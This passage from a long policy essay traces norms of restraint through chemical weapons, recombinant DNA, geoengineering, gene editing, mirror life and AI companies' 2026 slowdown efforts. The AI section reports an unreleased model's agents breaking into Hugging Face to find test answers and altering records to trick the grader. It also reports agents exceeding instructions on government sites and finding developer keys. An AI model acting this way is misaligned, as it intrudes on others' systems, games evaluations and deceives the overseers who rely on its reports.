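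The obvious explanation for this restraint is fear of retaliation. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. Churchill, who had no patience with moral objections, asked his military chiefs in 1944 to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas. Italy used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which couldn't retaliate. Japan used gas in China, which couldn't retaliate either, but not against American troops.

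Armies also did not have enough shells, protective clothing or training to fight with gas on a large scale, and many officers disliked a weapon that slowed their own advance and changed direction with the wind.

Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that this lack of preparation needs explaining too. Submarines and bombers also horrified people when they were new, but militaries trained with them and came to treat them as ordinary weapons. Gas was different because diplomats at The Hague had banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had used them in war. The ban failed in 1915, but it gave gas a reputation as a weapon that civilized countries don't use, which discouraged governments from preparing to fight with it. On this account, the norm failed to protect Ethiopia partly because many Europeans did not consider Ethiopians civilized.

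Price's theory explains why gas didn't become accepted as new weapons usually do. If fear of retaliation were the only restraint, states would hold back only against equals, so the best test is a case in which the enemy couldn't retaliate effectively. In early 1945 American planners considered gassing the Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima, which had no civilians left on it. Roosevelt reportedly refused, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island. He had publicly called gas an outlawed and inhumane weapon, and promised never to use it first. But Japan might still have retaliated in China, so fear of retaliation can't be ruled out even here. That fear was probably the main reason the European powers didn't use gas on each other, and the stigma made it easier for them to hold back.

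### When somebody breaks the rule

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988. Many governments feared an Iranian victory and did little beyond issuing condemnations. Iraq's attacks grew larger, and in March 1988 it killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. At first, the breach seems to have weakened the norm against chemical weapons. But five years later, governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession as well as use and provides for inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Revulsion at Iraq's attacks was one reason, though the end of the Cold War also made agreement easier.

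Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. The threat of force achieved more than condemnation had, but Syria kept some chemicals back and went on using chlorine and sarin, even after the United States bombed one of its air bases in 2017. OPCW members suspended its voting rights in 2021. The cheating ended, and Syria began to cooperate fully, only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomes the destruction of 42 leftover munitions in August 2026 and the return of Syria's rights.

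In Ukraine the chemical at issue is mostly CS, a tear gas that police may use on crowds but armies may not use in war. Russian drones drop it into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where other weapons can kill them. The OPCW first confirmed CS in samples from a trench and a grenade in November 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. The OPCW did not say who had used it. By then Ukraine had counted more than 4,600 gas attacks. The total passed 12,500 in March 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 12,5 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026) reported that it had reached 14,189 by the end of November and that 3,664 soldiers had sought treatment.

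Taken at face value, these figures suggest that attacks fell from almost 500 a month to about 200. They show that protests haven't stopped the attacks, but they are weak evidence that protests had any effect, because they come from one side in the war and don't all start from the same date, and the fighting itself may have changed.

Other countries have defended the norm mostly with words and votes. On November 25, 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and on the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent*. The day before, Russia had lost its fourth consecutive election to the OPCW's Executive Council. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reports 46 votes for Russia, 111 for Estonia and 117 for Poland. By late 2025, the EU had also sanctioned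 25 people and six companies over chemical weapons in general, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using banned chemicals itself, as reported in TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Nobody in this dispute defends chemical warfare, so the norm still affects what governments will admit. But Britain warned in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that the norm is under more pressure than at any time since countries signed the convention. The choice of CS, a tear gas, may be part of the problem. Schelling thought "none" was the easiest limit to keep, but tear gas makes that limit less clear because almost every government owns some and many people consider it harmless.

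### A lead that is decisive and secret

The three histories differ in how quickly rivals could see a breach, how much the cheat could gain and what they could do about it:

| | Fission secrecy | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | A published paper was obvious, but a secret bomb project was not | The Soviet program stayed largely hidden until a defector described it | Attacks leave victims and samples, but stockpiles are easier to hide |
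| Value to the cheat | Scientific credit, or possibly victory in the war | Large in theory, but doubtful against a nuclear power | Useful in some battles, seldom decisive |
| Response to a breach | Others published too | Private pressure, but no American return to germ weapons | Condemnation, sanctions and occasional air strikes |

A technology that could give its first owner a decisive lead combines the worst entries in this table. If a successful cheat would ruin its victim (*x* = −10), the earlier formula for tolerable suspicion implies that a side should hold back only if the chance that its rival is cheating is below about 8 percent. No government could have been that sure that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons program, or that Germany was not building a bomb.

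A cheat can also win before anyone detects it. The Soviet Union had been violating the convention for fourteen years when its scientist defected. If an illegal program has a 10 percent chance of exposure each year, it has a 77 percent chance of being exposed within fourteen years, but a program that needs only two years to win has an 81 percent chance of staying hidden until it does. The responses to Iraq, Syria and Russia all came after the attacks had begun, which is too late if the first use settles the contest.

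Breit's committee was in a better position than any of the later watchdogs because nearly every important American physics paper passed through a few editors, so it could stop a paper before the harm was done. A race that depended on a similar bottleneck, such as a rare material or machine, might allow similar control. *Paths Untaken* lists other features that have made restraint easier, including a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. It finds these weak or absent in AI.

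Governments could also try to make being cheated less disastrous, as the American nuclear arsenal did in 1969. If a side that had held back could catch up fast enough to raise *x* from −10 to 0, it could tolerate a 50 percent chance of cheating instead of only 8 percent. But the means of catching up may look much like a program ready to start. The Soviet Union's reserve factories would not have reassured any rival, even though they made no weapons in peacetime.

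## Whether scientists can hold back a promising field

Physicists withheld their fission results in 1940 to keep them from a wartime enemy. Since the 1970s, biologists and climate scientists have tried to restrain research in peacetime, before it had hurt anyone. Nuclear power and human challenge trials faced laws as well as public disapproval, but scientists in these newer fields often held back when no law required it. Some gave up work that could have made them famous or rich.

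### Seven months without certain experiments

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread the genes, so he postponed the experiment. By 1974 recombinant DNA had become much easier to make. Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and giving them genes from tumor viruses.

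Biologists seem to have complied almost completely. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the American ones depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Berg's group was advising. The letter did not restrict most of biology, and it called for a conference early the next year to decide how the work could resume. Since everyone was stopping at once, nobody expected to lose a discovery to a rival. Complying therefore meant a delay of about seven months.

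The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. The participants proposed matching precautions to risk. Some experiments would need only ordinary laboratory care, riskier ones would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab, and a few would stay off limits. In June 1976 the NIH began requiring its grantees to follow rules based on these proposals.

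Fear of lawsuits may deserve some of the credit for the rules scientists set at Asilomar, which people often remember as a triumph of conscience. In Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human." Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and by Campos's account the scientists didn't start to set rules until lawyers mentioned who would be liable for an accident.

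Critics also object that the organizers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Hardly anyone at the meeting spoke for the people living near the laboratories. Issues in Science and Technology recounts that the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, later held a public hearing on the evening the NIH announced its rules. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, while the city threatened to ban the research. The city's 1977 ordinance went beyond the federal rules by requiring inspections and a biohazards committee. Cambridge still became a center of the biotechnology industry, so stricter oversight doesn't seem to have driven the work away.

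The rules came under commercial pressure almost immediately. In early 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the gene for insulin used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team said it destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. It had to explain itself at a Senate hearing but kept its funding. The next year a Harvard group took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England to satisfy the rules, and failed because of contamination. A new company, Genentech, won the race with a chemically synthesized gene, which the strict rules for human DNA didn't cover. Genentech was also funded by investors, so the NIH had no grants to withdraw from it.

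Genentech and other companies mostly followed the NIH rules voluntarily. But the NIH was already relaxing them because the feared disasters had not happened, so the companies were giving up less each year. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter and came to regret it. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh quotes his complaint that colleagues were delaying research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers." The moratorium is good evidence that a profession can stop briefly while it assesses a danger, but weak evidence that it can give up something valuable for good.

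### A subject that climate scientists avoided

For decades, most climate scientists avoided research on cooling the planet artificially. Many feared that even discussing geoengineering would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. No letter or conference established this taboo, and it had no end date. Reviewers, funders and colleagues enforced it mainly by treating the subject as disreputable. Individual scientists gave up little because they could easily study something else, but everyone else may have lost a lot. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that sum, although the lack of research makes such figures very uncertain.

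In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* that called for research on putting sulfur into the upper atmosphere. Some colleagues opposed publishing it even after peer review, but the editor went ahead. Crutzen was too eminent for anyone to dismiss as a crank, and he suffered no obvious penalty. The surge of papers that followed suggests that many scientists had stayed away because of what they thought others would say, and a norm of that kind can collapse when one respected person ignores it.

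The norm against outdoor experiments lasted longer. A Harvard team wanted to release less than two kilograms of material from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 the team called off a test flight in Sweden, which would not have released anything, after objections from environmental groups and the council that represents the Indigenous Sámi. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The researchers had set up an independent advisory committee and followed its advice, so opponents could try to stop the work by persuading the committee.

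Private companies were harder to stop. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulfur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. The Mexican government said it would ban such experiments, so the company moved its launches to the United States, where federal law requires people to report weather modification but not to get approval for it. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to the public. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles and the equipment to spread them. Stardust says it will act only at the request of governments.

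AI Impacts thought that an oil executive who paid for geoengineering would sound like a villain from a Bond film. That is a good reason for an oil company to stay out, but a start-up has no older business to protect. Investors can also look to governments to pay for a cooler planet. If governments become customers, a company could earn a great deal even though the benefits go to everyone. But no government has to buy, and Stardust's promise leaves the decision with officials rather than scientists or investors.

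### The scientist who went ahead

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In December 2015, after a new tool called CRISPR had made editing much easier, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing. The organizers said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to make babies until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" in favor. Their statement included no penalties and didn't explain how to tell when society had reached a consensus.

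Two of the scientists behind these summits, David Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge, describe the second one, held in Hong Kong in November 2018, in a chapter of Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025). They had invited He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, to speak. As they arrived, they learned that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, born the month before, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a reliable way to keep infected men from passing it to their children.

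The organizers let He Jiankui speak, before about 400 people in the hall and more than a million watching online. Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter 44 years earlier, then told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community." Several American scientists had known of He's plans. Some say they tried to talk him out of it, but none raised a public alarm, and their disapproval did little good while it stayed private.

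The Chinese state punished He Jiankui more severely than his profession did. His university dismissed him, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, for practicing medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. He had expected a Nobel Prize, according to Zadeh, and still thinks people will one day see him as a pioneer. He may therefore have seen the profession's condemnation as temporary and worth enduring for lasting fame.

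When Baltimore and Lovell-Badge wrote their chapter, they knew of no later attempts, but they were reluctant to credit the summits' statements. Their caution seems right, since anyone tempted to copy He Jiankui could see that he had gone to prison and that editing could still damage DNA in unintended places. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can also avoid it by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one, so fertility clinics that held back were giving up a small market.

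That may be changing. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to work toward heritable editing to prevent disease. Preventive raised about $30 million. Both say they will study safety first. They could not just open a clinic in the United States, because since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew the ban every year, and the ban doesn't apply abroad.

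In May of the same year, three organizations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies, many of which edit the cells of existing patients in ways their children don't inherit. Another scandal over gene-edited babies could turn the public and regulators against that business too. Investors may be on both sides of this norm, because companies with an established product have a selfish reason to defend it, while newcomers have more to gain by breaking it.

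### An organism that nobody has made

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would reverse this. A mirror bacterium might work like an ordinary one, but immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria might fail to recognize it. If it escaped and could find enough food, it might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and it might be impossible to get rid of.

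The researchers who first pursued this goal didn't see the danger. About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists discussed the goal at a 2019 workshop for the US National Science Foundation. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes that "everybody" thought the idea was cool, and that no specialist in immunity or infectious disease was in the room. Chemists had warned as early as 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but almost nobody had followed up. A team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota received grants of around $4 million to work toward a mirror cell.

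The alarm came partly from outside the field. A charitable foundation now called Coefficient Giving paid Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks, including mirror bacteria. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists about them, and none could reassure him. Over the next two years a growing group, including Adamala and Glass, tried to find a flaw in the argument. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They thought mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away and recommended that research aimed at creating them "not be permitted" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

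Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, everyone who had been trying to create mirror bacteria had stopped. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who were outside the group, have long defended experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But their critic Wain-Hobson writes in *More tedium to call out* that they decided in 2026 that nobody should make mirror organisms. This suggests that the warning persuaded people who don't usually favor restrictions.

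Adamala and Glass gave up a goal they had worked toward for years, but they could continue their research on ordinary synthetic cells. They also seem to have given up little of practical value. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage, and reports that, by most accounts, the bacteria offer no substantial benefit. Glass's institute, JCVI, says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it can think of no application that would offset the risks. However, participants in the 2019 workshop had seen enormous potential for making new drugs, and scientists who have renounced a project may play down its value.

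Others think the danger is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects mirror organisms to struggle in the fierce competition for food, and says they would rank about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Some sugars occur in both mirror forms, even in dangerous germs, and the immune system can recognize both. Researchers could test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that can reproduce.

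Most scientists on both sides want to keep working on mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs. They disagree most about the mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would make mirror proteins. Adamala would stop short of building it, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent about a decade working toward a mirror ribosome and believes it could produce useful medicines. He thinks such a machine would still be far from a living organism. The mirror ribosome is the first serious test of the norm, because restraint would mean Zhu giving up a major scientific prize and perhaps a valuable product.

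Funders have done most of the enforcing so far. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they won't fund work toward mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Britain's main public funder went less far, listing mirror biology as a subject with a risk of misuse. In the same article, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he is disappointed that major scientific bodies haven't agreed to a moratorium even on work aimed directly at mirror life.

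The strongest step came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a broader policy on dangerous biology. Scientists who fail to report forbidden work can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must report such work even when someone else funds it. But the government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all such research by American organizations. In September 2026, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that no country had yet passed a law against mirror life.

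No one is known to have broken the norm, but hardly anyone could have yet. Scientists can't make all the parts of a mirror bacterium, and they have never made even an ordinary living bacterium from nonliving parts.

### When investors replace funders

In three of these fields, grants gave the profession much of its power. Suppose a forbidden result is worth 10 to the laboratory that gets it first, and the laboratory would lose 30 if it lost its grants. If the funder has a 50 percent chance of finding out, the expected loss is 15, so the laboratory is better off obeying. A company with no grants keeps the full 10. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, told Zadeh that funders and journals should become the gatekeepers for mirror life, because scientists' careers depend on them. She added that this would stop only "legitimate progress." A company that wants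 a product doesn't need to publish in a good journal.

A norm can survive the arrival of private investors. The early biotechnology companies followed rules that didn't bind them, and they had good reason to, since an accident or a hostile city council could have ruined the young industry. The rules also set out how to proceed, and a company can live with a requirement to use a sealed laboratory much more easily than with a ban on its only product. Preventive and Manhattan Genomics face that kind of ban, as Stardust would if governments rejected geoengineering altogether.

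Investors can also weaken a norm without intending to break it. Zadeh reports Glass's fear that a drug company will one day promise to build mirror life that is "completely safe" because it can't escape. Such a company might first develop mirror drugs and then a mirror ribosome, each profitable in itself. According to Verfassungsblog, one of the features that has made restraint easier in the past is a lack of profitable uses along the way, but mirror biology has such uses.

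As techniques get cheaper, a norm has to restrain more people. If ten laboratories could make a mirror bacterium, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of going ahead despite the norm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10 percent. With a hundred laboratories, it is about 63 percent. He Jiankui's experiment damaged the trust of a few families and put their children at risk, but other scientists could still refuse to copy him. If the warning about mirror life is correct, the harm from a single breach could be irreversible, so the norm would have to work better than the one against editing babies.

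### What a law would add

A law can bind people who don't care what their colleagues think and don't need a grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. One program covers the possession and use of certain germs and toxins, but most privately funded research falls outside federal rules. A company is therefore free to do mirror-life research that would lose a university its grants.

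Laws have their own weaknesses. China already had grounds to imprison He, but this didn't deter him. A temporary halt may also fail to stop the work. When the NIH ended a three-year halt on funding certain virus experiments in 2017, a number of results appeared at once, and Lentzos suspects that the work had continued during the halt. A badly written law can also stop useful research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter control of dangerous experiments, but he thinks the new American policy could be too loose or too strict, according to the article on 虎嗅网.

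Norms and laws have worked best together, when scientists identified a danger early and public authorities then enforced limits on those who ignored it. Asilomar led to grant conditions and city ordinances within two years. The campaign against mirror life has moved at a similar pace but has so far produced only grant conditions. The Carnegie Endowment has convened an international working group that is drafting proposals for governments. If Congress extends the July 2026 policy to privately funded research and China adopts a similar rule, researchers in both countries will have less reason to fear losing to rivals who ignore the rules.

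Heritable editing may provide an earlier answer about investors. A company might start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in a country with no law against it. If doctors, insurers and other companies then refused to deal with that company, it would show that the norm has force even without a court. If they competed to offer the same service, it would show that the norm had depended on the lack of a market. The equivalent test for geoengineering is whether any government buys a system before other countries have agreed to its use.

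For mirror life, the event to watch is the construction of the first working mirror ribosome. Its makers would have a commercially valuable tool and a shorter route to an organism that most of their colleagues believe nobody should create. They might open their laboratory to inspectors and accept limits on what they make with the ribosome, even if investors object. If they instead sell it to anyone who wants it, funders would lose much of their control over who can take the next step toward mirror life.

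## Whether rival AI companies can slow down together

Synthetic biologists who gave up work on mirror life seem to have lost little of practical value. AI companies have more to lose, since they already sell their technology and expect the next version to sell better. Before the summer of 2026, their promises were mostly about precautions they would take later.

### Promises with a way out

The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause didn't lead to one. Elon Musk signed it in March and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, now wants a slowdown, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

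Companies made if-then commitments instead. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon, the company would add certain safeguards before going further. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, concedes that these commitments were often vague and preliminary, but thinks a young industry learns faster by trying rough rules and revising them. But a company that can revise a rule can also loosen it when following it becomes expensive.

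Some companies made these rules depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward catastrophe. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had conditions that were easier to meet. OpenAI might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided OpenAI said so publicly and judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic then pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same.

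Clauses like these are prudent because they protect a company from being the only one to hold back. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can release all the others from their commitments. Anthropic's later pledge works like a treaty that binds nobody until everyone has joined, except that no one is responsible for deciding who has joined.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how the model's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the test's answers. To trick the automated grader, they then altered records of what they had done. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models and moved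 resources to safety.

In late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed too, although nobody has more power to slow down Anthropic. This suggests he was willing to hold back with others but not alone.

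John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Norms depend on shared expectations of this kind. But signing took little courage when a thousand colleagues and several bosses also signed.

Resigning is a greater sacrifice. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that the warning spread far beyond the industry, to musicians such as Sheryl Crow. Coxon's colleagues could learn from this example, unlike those of Rotblat, who had to keep his reasons to himself when he left the Manhattan Project.

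OpenAI had also lost employees. On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff it might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training could free computers for paying customers, so it might have cost OpenAI less than usual.

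### Amodei's proposal and the reply

Amodei published his essay the next day. He feared that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

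Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second would require a contract between companies or a law binding them all, and the third would require a treaty.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the plan within 48 hours. Altman said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Otherwise the endorsements required no sacrifice, and companies that are behind have a selfish reason to want limits on the leaders. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expects the others to find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Musk and Hassabis would have given better evidence of restraint by slowing down their own companies.

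OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice two weeks later. It disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, and within hours it paused the training of its latest models. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the agents had found developer keys at the Department of Education and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says the company accepted a real competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing what standards its rivals were using. Fear of a worse incident or of regulators could explain the decision without any norm. Still, OpenAI paused without waiting for anyone else, which its earlier promises had not clearly required.

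### China, the president and the stock market

President Trump responded to Amodei by calling fear of AI a hoax. In late September he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was leading China. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

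The plan asks China to cooperate while denying it advanced chips. The New Indian Express compares this to the "subversion" outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. It argues that China would join a pause if it feared the disaster more, and that taking away its chips would not increase that fear. This is a fair objection to the plan as diplomacy, but in the same model a larger lead makes it safer for the leader to pause alone, which is a reason to restrict chips.

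An American slowdown may also slow China down, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. If following saves them six months and American companies hold back new models for an extra six months, the gap may hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it.

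This supports a slowdown of months, which may not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate with China.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised $81 billion, the most on record. OpenAI postponed its own offering beyond 2026, saying it would continue its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf thinks a company in that position shouldn't decide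 how fast everyone goes, even if Amodei is sincere.

### When an agreement may be illegal

Rival companies can't simply sign a contract to slow down, because American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they offer. Good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it could ban competitive bids because competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

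Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called. They claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

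A norm might achieve legally what a contract between the same companies could not. Each company is allowed to slow down for its own reasons, even if it hopes the others will follow, because similar behavior alone doesn't prove an agreement. But companies learn what their rivals expect partly from public statements, and the subscribers are using those statements as evidence of a conspiracy.

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused an Anthropic co-founder of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging the company's leaders sincere. After Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set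 the limits for everyone. *The American Conservative* argues that only rich companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation.

A sincere company can still propose rules that suit it, so sincerity doesn't answer this objection. The rules themselves matter more. A mandatory safety audit may cost a small company a larger share of its income than a big one. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, would lose the most from that delay.

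### From a pledge to deadlines

Amodei had already complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about how slowly governments deal with AI. He compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence was quicker. Companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, only days after he had refused to slow the industry down.

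On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These commitments are more definite than a call for caution, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are still voluntary rather than contractual, though the government could create problems for a company that ignored the deadlines. The deadlines also concern who checks the companies, not how fast they may develop AI.

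### Outsiders with a badge

In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Amodei compares such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the evaluators lack a bank examiner's independence, since the company decides what access they get.

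A METR report from November 5 illustrates the problem. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, on well-specified tests, its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors speed up. Inspections between states also risk revealing information that helps a rival.

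OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with a limited scope. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says they haven't delivered full employee-like access, partly because they have secrets to protect. The American Conservative also questions METR's independence, because a co-founder of one of its funders now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

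In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can fail if a firm can hide its progress for too long. Evaluators could help only if they were free to tell rivals what they found. In the successful villages Ostrom studied, monitors answered to everyone who used the shared resource. At present, each AI company negotiates its own terms with evaluators, and its rivals have no say.

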